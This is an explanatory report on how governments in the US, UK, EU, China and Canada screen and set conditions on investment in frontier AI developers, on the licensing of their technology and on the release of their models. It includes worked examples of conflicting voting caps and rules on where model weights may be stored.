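# Conflicting government conditions on the acquisition, funding and licensing of frontier AI developers

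## What conditions do governments attach, and when do two sets of them conflict?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western ones, and Chinese ones include Moonshot and Alibaba. Many governments regard the knowledge inside these companies as a security matter. A government may therefore set conditions for its approval when a foreigner wants to buy or take a stake in such a company, or when the company wants to license its technology abroad or release a new model. EU law calls such a condition a "mitigating measure". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), which governs the screening of foreign investments and applies from January 2028, defines this as any condition that a member state sets to remove an investment's likely harm to security or public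 order.

One developer usually answers to several governments. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, its parent company in California, and users across much of the world. The government under whose law a company is incorporated has the clearest claim on it, but others have claims too. Export controls, which require permission before technology, software or know-how passes to foreigners, can cover what research staff know as well as files. A government may also claim authority over technology because it originated at home, as China did with Manus, an AI-agent company that had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it. Governments also scrutinise investors' nationality. According to a briefing on defence deals published by Mondaq, many regulators look through a fund's structure to the people who supply its money, because those people may have influence whatever their formal voting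 rights. Data centres matter because they hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it.

Governments can also attach conditions to a developer because it has users in their territory. The chipmaker Cerebras (2026) warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Even a country with none of these links may have an interest. The preamble to the EU's investment screening regulation gives the example of a purchase in one member state that affects the security of another through the target's supply chain.

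Governments have reviewed few foreign purchases of frontier AI developers yet, so most published conditions concern defence, telecoms and chip companies. Largely the same legal powers apply to AI developers, and the EU regulation will oblige every member state to require prior approval when foreigners buy into companies that research or develop certain AI technologies.

### Four events that draw conditions

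An acquisition gives the buyer control of everything the company has, including its weights, staff and contracts. British ministers can issue a binding final order to put conditions on a purchase, prohibit it, or reverse it after it has closed. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Ultra Cyber Limited by Airbus Defence Limited* (2026), a notice dated 2 December 2026, records one such order. The order lets Airbus take all the shares and voting rights in Ultra Cyber, a British cybersecurity company, according to Business Quarter's *Government imposes conditions on Airbus acquisition* (2026). In return, the business must meet agreed standards of security and corporate governance and keep supplying products and services to the British government. The order names these areas but does not set out every commitment.

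Airbus had agreed in March to buy Ultra Cyber from Cobham Ultra, which the private equity firm Advent owns. Airbus also bought the German security specialist Infodas in 2024 and completed its purchase of the French company Quarkslab in October 2026. Airbus (2026) describes its aim as becoming a leading "multi-sovereign" cyber company in Europe, which in practice means one parent company with sensitive businesses under three governments. The published British terms allow this. Germany and France could each ask for the same standards and continuity from the business in its own country, and Airbus could comply with all three sets of conditions.

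Governments intervene even in minority investments that don't change who controls a company. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a running list, includes orders on the purchase of a 12.93% stake in Paragraf, a British maker of graphene electronics, by an investor from the United Arab Emirates, and on a 24.5% stake in the telecoms group BT. Governments can also impose conditions on the company that receives the money. Before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, G42 had to cut off the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025).

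A licence transfers technology without any change in share ownership. The British list includes such a case, an order concerning know-how related to SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, a vision-sensing technology. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a contract letting a foreign cloud company host its weights.

Release permission is any government approval, formal or in practice, that a developer needs before it offers a model to the public or to foreigners. It can be required even when there is no buyer or partner. A company is sold only occasionally but may release several models a year, so a developer that has met every condition of its purchase can face new conditions a few months later.

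### The kinds of condition

Governments that intervene in a deal tend to attach conditions rather than block it. British officials assessed 1,220 notifications in the financial year 2025–26, and 95.6% needed no further investigation, Business Quarter reports. Ministers made nine final orders, eight allowing the purchase with conditions and one prohibiting it. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of US businesses and stakes in them. It adopted conditions on 25 of the notices that companies filed in 2025, about 12%, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and in 15 of those cases it cleared the deal under an agreement with the parties. The EU regulation lets a member state prohibit or unwind an investment only where nothing else deals adequately with the risk.

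Limits on ownership and voting rights determine who can control a company. In 2025 CFIUS required mechanisms such as voting trusts and proxy agreements, under which someone other than the foreign owner casts the votes. The conditions on U.S. Steel's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan were more unusual. An earlier presidential order had prohibited the sale, but President Trump allowed it in June 2025 on condition of a national security agreement and a perpetual "golden share". That share gives the US government a right of consent over specified matters, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

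Other conditions concern who runs the company. In defence deals, Spain can require directors to be Spanish nationals, and it can make a foreign buyer accept Spanish co-investors or build firewalls around sensitive information, according to the Mondaq briefing. Britain set a milder condition for Manx Telecom, where the final order required the appointment of a senior executive to oversee a new cyber security group, according to Dechert. A company can easily satisfy one nationality rule, but if two governments each require a majority of their own citizens on the same board, it can comply with both only if some directors hold both nationalities.

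Ultra Cyber's earlier history gives an example of conditions on headquarters and research. It belonged to Ultra Electronics, a British defence group that Advent-owned Cobham bought after ministers cleared the deal in July 2022 (the trade body ADS, *UK Government clears acquisition of Ultra by Cobham*, 2022). The UK Government's *Proposed acquisition of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited* sets out the economic commitments that the buyer made separately from its national security undertakings. The buyer would maintain a corporate headquarters of the Ultra group in the UK, raise spending on engineering research and development by at least 20% by the end of three years, and continue in good faith with a plan for a cyber centre in Maidenhead, where most of Ultra Cyber's 200-odd staff now work. The commitment to maintain *a* headquarters in the UK leaves room for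 another one elsewhere. CFIUS, by contrast, has required that certain facilities, equipment and operations be located *only* in the United States, so a company under that condition could not also meet a second government's demand to locate the same operations in its own country.

Conditions on technology and data would affect a frontier developer most directly. The EU regulation's list of measures and CFIUS's list for 2025 are both broad enough to cover model weights, though neither names them. CFIUS prohibited or limited the transfer of intellectual property, trade secrets and technical information, restricted access to authorised persons, and required companies to notify the government and wait for its non-objection before changing where they store data. The EU list includes an obligation to store and process specific data within the Union.

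The conditions Airbus accepted for Ultra Cyber include continued supply to the state. The UK Government's December 2024 order, *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Ultra Nuclear Limited (UK)* (2024), requires the buyer, Curtiss-Wright, to keep a UK facility that continues to supply British defence programmes. CFIUS's supply conditions run for a defined period and may reserve rights for the US government in case the company decides to leave a line of business.

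Requirements for safety testing before release come from product law and release permissions, and are on neither list. According to Cerebras's summary for its shareholders, the EU's AI Act introduces conformity assessments (checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale), risk assessments and separate duties for general-purpose models. Testing conditions mostly add to one another without conflicting, because a developer can run one government's tests and then another's. They would conflict if a government forbade the developer to show an unreleased model to foreign testers.

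### The overlap test

A company could adopt many arrangements for who holds which votes, who sits on the board, where the weights are kept, and whom it must supply. Each government would accept some of these arrangements, and the deal can proceed only under one that both accept. If at least one usable arrangement satisfies both governments, but fewer satisfy both than satisfy either one alone, the conditions are cumulative, and the company can meet them all at some added cost. If no arrangement satisfies both, the conditions conflict, and the company cannot resolve the conflict because only a government can change its own terms.

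The company and its investors also have their own set of arrangements that they would find worth having. CFIUS reported seven notices from 2025 in which the parties abandoned their deal, either because CFIUS could not identify measures that would resolve the risk or because they chose not to accept the measures it proposed. One government's terms were enough to end those deals, so an abandoned deal is poor evidence of a conflict between governments. The line between the two categories is also less clear in practice, because two governments' terms may overlap only in arrangements that make the business no longer worth buying.

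Many conditions set a minimum or maximum for some quantity, which makes conflicts quick to check. A company can satisfy two maximums on the same quantity by observing the lower one, and two minimums by meeting the higher one. It cannot satisfy both conditions if one government's minimum is above another's maximum. Minimums on different quantities can also conflict if the quantities share a fixed total. For example, if governments A and B each require their own citizens to hold 51% of the votes, the company cannot comply with both because the shares would total 102%.

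With three governments, checking them two at a time can mislead. Suppose the developer will keep its weights at a single site. A would accept a site in A or B, B would accept one in B or C, and C would accept one in C or A. Every pair of governments can agree on a site, yet no site suits all three. (This cannot happen when every term is a range on one scale, such as one holder's percentage of the votes. There, if each pair of ranges overlaps, all of them do.)

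Outsiders can rarely check whether two governments' conditions on a real deal conflict. The British government publishes a notice of each final order but need not disclose every commitment. CFIUS reports to Congress each year but publishes only an unclassified, anonymised version, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) describes. Often only the company and its lawyers have seen both sets of terms.

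### An invented deal

Suppose a state fund from country B plans to invest in a developer governed by country A's law. Country A caps any foreign holder at 20% of the votes, but country B requires its fund to hold at least 25%. The two conditions conflict because no share of the votes satisfies both.

Suppose B cares mainly about the return on its money and asks only for 25% of the economic value. With a single class of shares this changes nothing, because each share carries both a vote and a claim on the profits. But if the company issues non-voting shares, the fund can take 25 million of them and hold a quarter of the value with no votes, which suits both governments.

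The fund can keep some votes by taking x million voting shares and 25 − x million non-voting ones. Everyone else holds 75 million voting shares, so the fund's portion of the votes is x / (75 + x), which reaches 20% at x = 18.75. A split of 20 million voting and 5 million non-voting shares would breach A's cap, because non-voting shares drop out of the total and the fund would have 20 million of 95 million votes, about 21%.

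G42 tried something close to this with Cerebras, which makes AI chips and is not itself a frontier developer. G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, and the two companies notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They later changed the agreement to non-voting shares and sought to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over such securities, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. The Cerebras prospectus of May 2026 describes a class of stock, Class N, with the same rights as the other common stock except on voting and conversion. CFIUS cleared the sale in March 2025. But G42 had accounted for 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and a customer that large has leverage even without votes. By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, after the connection had delayed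 its plans to go public, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported. The preamble to the EU regulation includes contracts and supplier relationships among the ways an investor may take part in control. Non-voting shares therefore satisfy A only if its concern is voting power rather than other forms of influence.

The invented deal could also include a second pair of terms, in which A forbids the weights to leave its territory and B insists on holding a copy. The governments can't settle this by dividing what is in dispute, as they could with votes, because a copy is either in B or it isn't. Redrafting can help only by returning to why each government wants its term.

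| Redraft | Helps when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts guaranteed use of the model on servers in A | B wants the service for its ministries | B fears that A will cut the service off |
| B's experts test the model inside A | B wants to know what the model can do | B wants to run it |
| A allows a copy in B that runs only with a key that A keeps | A cares about control and not about location | B wants to run the model without A's consent |
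| A allows a copy at a guarded site in B, under A's own staff | A fears theft by third parties | A fears B's government |

Guaranteed use is the most promising of these, since it turns B's demand into a supply condition of a kind that Britain and the United States already write. Redrafting can't help if A wants to be able to cut off B's access and B wants a copy of the weights to prevent that. The parties also have no deal until they settle both the shares and the weights, though B might give up its copy in return for a larger share of the value.

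### Terms that change after closing

Suppose the shares and the weights are settled, the deal closes, and the fund holds its 18.75 million voting shares. Two years later A lowers its cap from 20% to 10% of the votes. The fund can comply by swapping about 10.4 million voting shares for non-voting ones, and B still has its quarter of the value. If A instead caps foreign holders at 15% of the *value*, no holding satisfies both conditions and the fund has to sell. The fund can also breach the original 20% cap without buying any shares. If the company buys back 5 million voting shares from other holders, the fund's share of the votes rises to 21.1%.

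Governments sometimes revise their conditions soon after imposing them. The UK Government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026), an order on a purchase by Willow Vision, came into force on 1 July 2026, and by 5 August the government had issued a notice of variation. There had already been a final order on an earlier buyer's acquisition of an 80.2% stake in the same company, by FTDI Holding. Whether a variation loosens or tightens the terms, a second government that matched its own conditions to the first version has to review them.

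A government may also intervene after a deal closes. HSF Kramer notes that CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires. In February 2026 the US Department of Justice sued in federal court to enforce a presidential order that the Chinese company Suirui sell its interest in Jupiter Systems, an American business. The department called the case the first of its kind, and Dechert concludes that parties who close without CFIUS clearance remain exposed to review, divestment and litigation. By contrast, the EU regulation sets time limits for investments that need no prior approval. Member states must be able to intervene for at least 15 months after completion, but for no more than five years.

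Some conditions are designed to leave decisions until later. The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the U.S. government consent rights with no end date, so nobody could have known at closing whether its future decisions would conflict with another government's terms. A conflict can also arise later from a separate decision. Suppose government B approves a purchase on condition that the developer always supply B's ministries with its newest model, and government A raises no objection. If A refuses a year later to let the developer export its newest model, the developer can no longer obey both governments, even though neither has changed the terms it agreed to at closing.

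Conflicts that emerge after a deal closes are harder to repair for an AI developer than for a steelmaker. A court can order a sale of shares, but it cannot make people forget what they have learned or reliably verify that a foreign holder has deleted every copy of the weights. The EU regulation requires approval before completion in its most sensitive sectors because an investor may gain irreversible access to information and technology as soon as the deal is done.

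## Which governments can review the purchase or funding of a frontier AI developer?

A government can usually review a deal when the company being bought or funded has a business in its territory. American, British and French authorities could each review a foreign group's purchase of a Californian developer with laboratories in London and Paris. Most such reviews are investment screening, in which a government examines foreign purchases or stakes for risks to security or public order. The United States also has outbound investment controls, which restrict what its own investors may fund abroad.

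### Purchases and stakes in the United States

CFIUS is a committee of government agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It can review deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, certain real estate purchases and leases, and certain non-controlling investments, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains. Non-controlling investments count only if the business deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

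CFIUS can review these smaller investments, whatever their size, if they give the investor a board seat or observer's place, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. For example, it can review a state fund's purchase of 2% of a developer if the fund gets an observer's seat on the board, but generally not if the fund gets none of these rights.

Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals. Investors must file at least 30 days before closing if a foreign government owns 49% or more of the investor and the investor is taking 25% or more of a sensitive business. They must also file if the business makes critical technology that would need an export licence to be sent to the investor. So if the US government began to require a licence for sending model weights to some country, investors from that country could have to file before taking even a minority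 stake in the developer.

CFIUS has 45 days to review a notice and another 45 to investigate, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can negotiate or impose conditions itself, but only the President can prohibit a deal, and he has 15 days to decide. To do so, he must find credible evidence that the deal threatens national security and that other laws don't protect against the threat sufficiently. Companies that file get a safe harbour, meaning the government generally can't reopen a deal once CFIUS has said in writing that it has finished with it. CFIUS's power to call in closed deals, which has no time limit, is therefore a risk mainly for companies that don't file.

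### Suirui and Jupiter

The lawsuit against Suirui, the first of its kind, concerns a deal that had closed six years earlier. Jupiter Systems, a Californian company of about 30 people, makes the processors and software that run the walls of screens in command centres, and has sold them to every branch of the American military. Suirui, a Chinese videoconferencing company, bought it in February 2020 for $7.5 million and did not tell CFIUS. Suirui thought the deal was too small and that a filing might be too expensive, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026).

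CFIUS learned in 2024 that Suirui had bought Jupiter and asked the companies for a formal notice. In December of that year it told Jupiter that the purchase created national security risks. One concern was that China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company, held 8.9% of Suirui. CFIUS offered to let Suirui keep Jupiter as a passive owner with restricted access to Jupiter's products, data and systems. Jupiter would also have needed US citizens as its top executives, outside cybersecurity audits and full disclosure of its foreign ownership. Suirui and Jupiter rejected the terms and, after five phone calls in January 2025, withdrew from the talks.

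President Trump prohibited Suirui's purchase of Jupiter on 8 July 2025 and gave Suirui 120 days to sell. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026, according to the complaint the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed six days after that date. The government asked the court to order the sale and to hand Jupiter to a third party until the sale (Vesey, 2026, *DOJ Sues To Enforce President Trump's Order*).

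Neither side disputed that courts can't review the President's findings, so the companies challenged the procedure. They argued that CFIUS should have disclosed all the unclassified evidence behind its conclusion, and that nobody had shown any harm to national security in the years since the deal closed. Judge Amir Ali rejected the Justice Department's argument that a district court could not hear the procedural challenge, but he found that CFIUS had told the companies enough for them to respond. He also accepted that the risk was imminent, and on 26 May 2026 he put Jupiter under a court-appointed receiver. A foreign owner in this position can therefore contest how the government reached its decision, but has little chance of contesting the decision itself, even after years without an incident.

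Suirui and Jupiter had appealed by 29 May (Mathur-Ashton, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*, 2026). The dispute was still running in August, and Jupiter was close to bankruptcy, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026).

Suirui also claimed to be caught between two governments. Its founder, Shu Cheng, wrote to American officials that the company had to comply with Chinese and US requirements at the same time and reported each meeting to the Chinese authorities. A Jupiter executive testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company. Suirui turned down an offer of less than $10.5 million from NanoLumens, a company in Georgia, whose chief executive says the discussions were exploratory and never became formal negotiations. Suirui also held unsuccessful talks with at least three Emirati companies. If Beijing would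 have refused every buyer that CFIUS approved, the two governments' terms conflicted in the strict sense. The evidence that Beijing would have done so is weak, because it rests on what Suirui said it expected while it was asking for more time.

CFIUS first contacted Jupiter four years after the sale, a delay that would give a frontier developer's owner ample time to copy its weights. Jupiter's former chief executive says he refused to give Shu the company's software code and customer data, which Shu wanted. Its former head of sales says Suirui got access to the whole system after the chief executive left, but another Jupiter executive told the court that Suirui had never sought engineering or software data.

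### American money going abroad

Under the American outbound investment rules, in force since 2 January 2025, no authority approves a deal in advance. Investors must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" and then work out for themselves whether the rules prohibit the deal, require them to notify the Treasury, or don't apply.

The current rules cover investments in companies connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. They prohibit American investment in an AI developer if its system is designed exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or if the developer intends such a use among others. They also prohibit investment if training the system took more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors need only notify the Treasury about certain other uses, or about systems trained with more than 10^23 operations.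 The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the proposed rule that would replace these tiers, reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the Treasury announced its first civil penalty on 7 October 2026.

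On 22 October 2026, the Treasury published proposed rules to carry out the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), they would prohibit covered investments in any Chinese company that develops any AI system. The proposal calls these "super intelligence" systems because an executive order of September 2026 changed the official term. Comments are due by 7 December 2026 and the final rule by 13 March 2027. The current rules apply until the new ones take effect.

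The Treasury's reason for dropping the thresholds is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can now pick out advanced models, and the example of DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model of December 2024, supports this. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per training token. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by this estimate. Under those thresholds, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek after only notifying the Treasury, provided the investment wasn't separately barred because of the system's uses.

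A flat ban closes that gap but also covers many companies that are not frontier developers. A company that adds to the capability of somebody else's model, for instance by building an agent on top of it, would count as a developer. The only express exception is for companies that use an off-the-shelf system strictly internally and for non-commercial purposes. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) concludes that the ban would probably cover most companies in China with an AI-enabled product.

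The proposal would also widen the rules in ways that matter for companies with a foot in several countries:

- It would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, although The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) points out that the Maduro government no longer exists.
- An AI company with its legal seat elsewhere could count as Chinese if its managers run it mainly from China, or if a Chinese person controls it by contract.
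- Americans who sit on the boards or investment committees of foreign funds already risk breaking the rules if they knowingly direct a prohibited deal. That liability would extend to deals that are only notifiable.
- Investors could ask the Treasury for non-binding feedback on a specific planned deal, though the Treasury could decline to answer.

Civil penalties could reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal. The Treasury could also force an investor to sell. The rules have no equivalent of CFIUS's mitigation agreements, so a fund that wants to join a financing round at a Chinese developer such as Moonshot could not negotiate conditions that would allow it to invest.

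### China

China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment took effect in January 2021. An office within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, runs the reviews. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce lead the office jointly. Foreign investors must file before they take actual control of a business in important information technology, internet services or key technologies. In defence-related sectors, they must file whether or not they gain control.

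The measures define control broadly. An investor has control if it holds at least half of the shares, if it holds fewer but its votes can significantly influence the board or the shareholders' meeting, or if any other arrangement gives it significant influence over business decisions, staff, finances or technology. An investor with few or no shares could therefore have control through an exclusive computing contract that gives it a say over research plans. The measures also cover indirect investment, which gives officials a basis for examining a sale between two offshore companies if one of them owns a Chinese business.

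The office has 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary. A general review takes up to 30 more, and a special review a further 60, which the office can extend in special circumstances. Time the parties spend supplying extra documents does not count toward these limits, and they may not go ahead with the deal while the office is deciding. The office can approve a deal with conditions if those conditions can remove the risk and the parties accept them in writing. It can order investors who refuse to file, or who break the conditions, to sell their shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Under the Foreign Investment Law these decisions are final, so a foreign buyer cannot get a hearing like the one Suirui got in Washington.

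### European Union

Until January 2028, EU countries screen AI deals under national laws that differ widely. Croatia and Cyprus still had no screening system when negotiations on the new regulation opened in June 2025, and France and the Netherlands currently have no explicit power to call in deals after closing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). From 17 January 2028, every member state must have a screening system that meets common minimum requirements. Deals already closed or under review on that date stay under the old framework.

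Annex I, point 3, of the European Union's regulation defines covered AI in two parts. The first covers general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications. The second covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk" under Article 51 of the AI Act, and systems based on those models. The AI Act applies that label to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

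A developer of frontier models in the EU will almost certainly fall within this definition. Even a European equivalent of DeepSeek V3, which would be below the threshold for the presumption, could be covered if the Commission designated it or a national authority treated it as suitable for defence work. The definition is less clear for smaller companies, because the annex includes AI systems based on the listed models, although Wolters Kluwer summarises it as a list of models. On a literal reading, a start-up in Lyon that builds legal software on a leading American model develops a covered system, and a foreign buyer would need approval to acquire it. The Commission has promised guidelines on screening in strategic sectors, which could clarify whether such companies are covered.

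The duty to obtain approval before closing applies to investors from outside the EU and to EU companies they control, so an American group can't avoid a review by buying a French developer through its Irish subsidiary. The duty doesn't apply when a foreign company sets up a new laboratory, although member states may choose to screen that too.

The national authority has 45 calendar days from a complete filing to decide whether it needs an in-depth investigation. The regulation sets no deadline for the investigation itself, so a buyer can't calculate the longest possible wait from EU law alone. Authorities must hear the parties before imposing conditions or prohibiting a deal, and the parties can challenge the decision in court.

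Each EU member state makes its own decision. The Commission and other member states can send opinions and comments, which the deciding state must consider but doesn't have to follow. If it disagrees, it must explain why. A developer with subsidiaries in France, Germany and Spain could therefore need three approvals, although the three states must try to align their timing.

If investors skip a required filing, the authority must be able to review the deal for at least 24 months after closing, and member states may allow longer. If a buyer hid for as long as Suirui did, a 24-month period would end before the authorities noticed.

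### The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies to both British and foreign buyers. A buyer must notify the government before its holding in a company active in one of 17 sensitive fields passes 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes. If the buyer closes without approval, the purchase is legally void.

AI is one of the 17 fields. The definition adopted in 2021 covers companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. It depends on what the AI is for, not how capable it is, and doesn't mention general-purpose models. A frontier developer would probably still meet it, because its models analyse images and find software vulnerabilities. In July 2025 the government consulted on revising several of the definitions, including this one.

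Ministers can also call in deals that don't require notification, including smaller stakes that bring material influence over a company's policy and purchases of assets such as intellectual property. They must do so within six months of learning of a deal and within five years of its closing, though the five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer skipped a mandatory notification. The first review takes up to 30 working days and a full assessment up to another 30, which ministers can extend by 45 and then further if the buyer agrees. A full assessment can end in a final order like the one for Ultra Cyber.

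The Investment Canada Act provides for two reviews. The "net benefit" review applies when a foreign investor takes control of a Canadian business above a certain value. The investor must satisfy the minister that the purchase benefits Canada, and buyers often promise to keep jobs, research or a head office in the country. The national security review applies to investments of any value, including minority stakes. The government's guidelines list AI among the sensitive technologies and call for closer scrutiny of investors that a foreign state owns or influences. A foreign state fund that took a few per cent of Cohere, a model developer in Toronto, could therefore face a national security review but not a net benefit review.

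A security review can take up to 200 days, or longer if the investor agrees. The minister can accept binding undertakings, and the federal cabinet can block a deal, attach conditions or order a sale. If an investor takes a minority stake that it isn't required to report, the government has five years to open a review, or 45 days if the investor files voluntarily. Amendments passed in 2024 allow the government to require filing before closing in sectors it names by regulation.

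### Deals that can escape review

Small stakes without special rights are the easiest to keep out of review, though countries draw the line differently. The EU regulation excludes purely financial investments made with no intention to influence the company. CFIUS applies the rights test described above, which is why G42 moved to non-voting shares in Cerebras. Canada can in principle review any minority stake on security grounds. Under the American outbound proposal, a US investor could still put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as a passive partner, or more with a binding assurance that the fund won't use that money for prohibited deals. A new exception for deals of up to $50,000 would not apply to AI.

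Partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs are harder to classify. The cloud company invests in the lab, and the lab spends much of the money on the cloud company's computing. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began this way in 2019, and Amazon and Google made similar investments in Anthropic. These deals were between American companies, so CFIUS had no foreign buyer to examine, and competition authorities did most of the reviewing.

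Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that its merger rules did not apply to three AI partnerships, each for a different reason. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for the rules to cover Amazon's partnership with it. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Both regulators decided only whether merger law applied, not whether the partnerships were harmless.

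The same partnership with a foreign cloud company could have a different outcome under investment screening. EU authorities can consider influence gained through contracts, and China's definition of control is at least as wide. A lab that can train its models only in one foreign partner's data centres gives that partner influence beyond any shares it owns.

A company can also license a lab's technology and hire its staff without buying the lab. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, and paid for a licence to its models, while Inflection carried on as a separate company. The CMA decided that the staff and the licence together amounted to a business, so the deal counted as a merger, which it then cleared. Germany's competition authority agreed that such a deal can be a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it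 to review the deal. The European Commission dropped its inquiry after the member states that had referred the case withdrew their requests. They withdrew because the EU's top court had ruled, in a case about the cancer-test company Grail, that the Commission could not accept such referrals from states that had no power to review the merger themselves.

The CMA's approach shows that authorities can look past the form of a deal, but some investment screening laws make this easier than others. The British act covers purchases of intellectual property and know-how, so ministers could call in the licence on its own. The EU regulation defines a foreign investment as one that provides capital and allows the investor to take part in managing or controlling the target. A foreign company that pays a French lab for a licence and hires its researchers one by one gains no such power, even if little of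 the lab remains. CFIUS's rules require that enough has changed hands to amount to a US business, which is harder to show for a non-exclusive licence and a series of job offers. The American outbound proposal addresses part of this problem because its exemption for ordinary commercial contracts that are secondary to a covered deal would not apply to contracts that transfer technology or technical knowledge.

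In January 2026 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review. The same month, the British government consulted on clearer tests for when the CMA can review a deal, including the material influence test that the CMA had applied to Microsoft and Google.

The table compares the rules for a foreign investor in a frontier developer, with the American outbound rules in a row of their own.

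| System | What triggers it | Who decides | Time limits | Conditions | Power to unwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, inbound | Foreign control, or a smaller stake with board, information or decision rights in a sensitive business | CFIUS; only the President can prohibit | 45 + 45 days, sometimes 15 more, then 15 for the President | Yes | Yes, with no time limit if nobody filed |
| United States, outbound | An American investment in listed technology in China | The investor classifies the deal; the Treasury enforces | Notice within 30 days after closing | No | The Treasury can force a sale |
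| China | Actual control, broadly defined, in key technologies; any stake in defence sectors | Office housed in the NDRC | 15 + 30 + 60 working days, extendable | Yes | Yes |
| EU member states, from January 2028 | Participation in the management or control of a company that develops covered AI | Each member state | 45 days, then no EU deadline | Yes | Yes; for at least 24 months after closing if nobody filed |
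| United Kingdom | Holdings above 25%, 50% or 75% in 17 fields; call-in for material influence and assets | A cabinet minister | 30 + 30 + 45 working days, longer by agreement | Yes | Yes; call-in normally within five years |
| Canada | Any foreign stake, for security; control above a set value, for net benefit | The minister, then the federal cabinet | Up to 200 days for security, longer by agreement | Yes | Yes; review can open up to five years after an unreported minority deal |

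## Which governments decide whether a frontier model may be released or exported?

A frontier developer with no foreign buyer or investor may still need permission to release a model, for example under its home country's export law, and it must follow product rules wherever it has users. These rules all apply at once in a public launch, because developers usually offer an online model in dozens of countries on the same day.

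American export rules also apply within a company. Releasing technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even if that person works in the company's San Francisco office. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A developer may therefore need a licence before its foreign engineers can work on a model.

### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

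Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned early release to "trusted partners", and help officials pick those partners. The public launch could come later.

The order does not authorise agencies to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government had not published any procedures, standards or definitions as of July.

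### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power to send Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which requires a single company to get a licence for particular exports without any published rule. The letter covered Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and a more limited distribution, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

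The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

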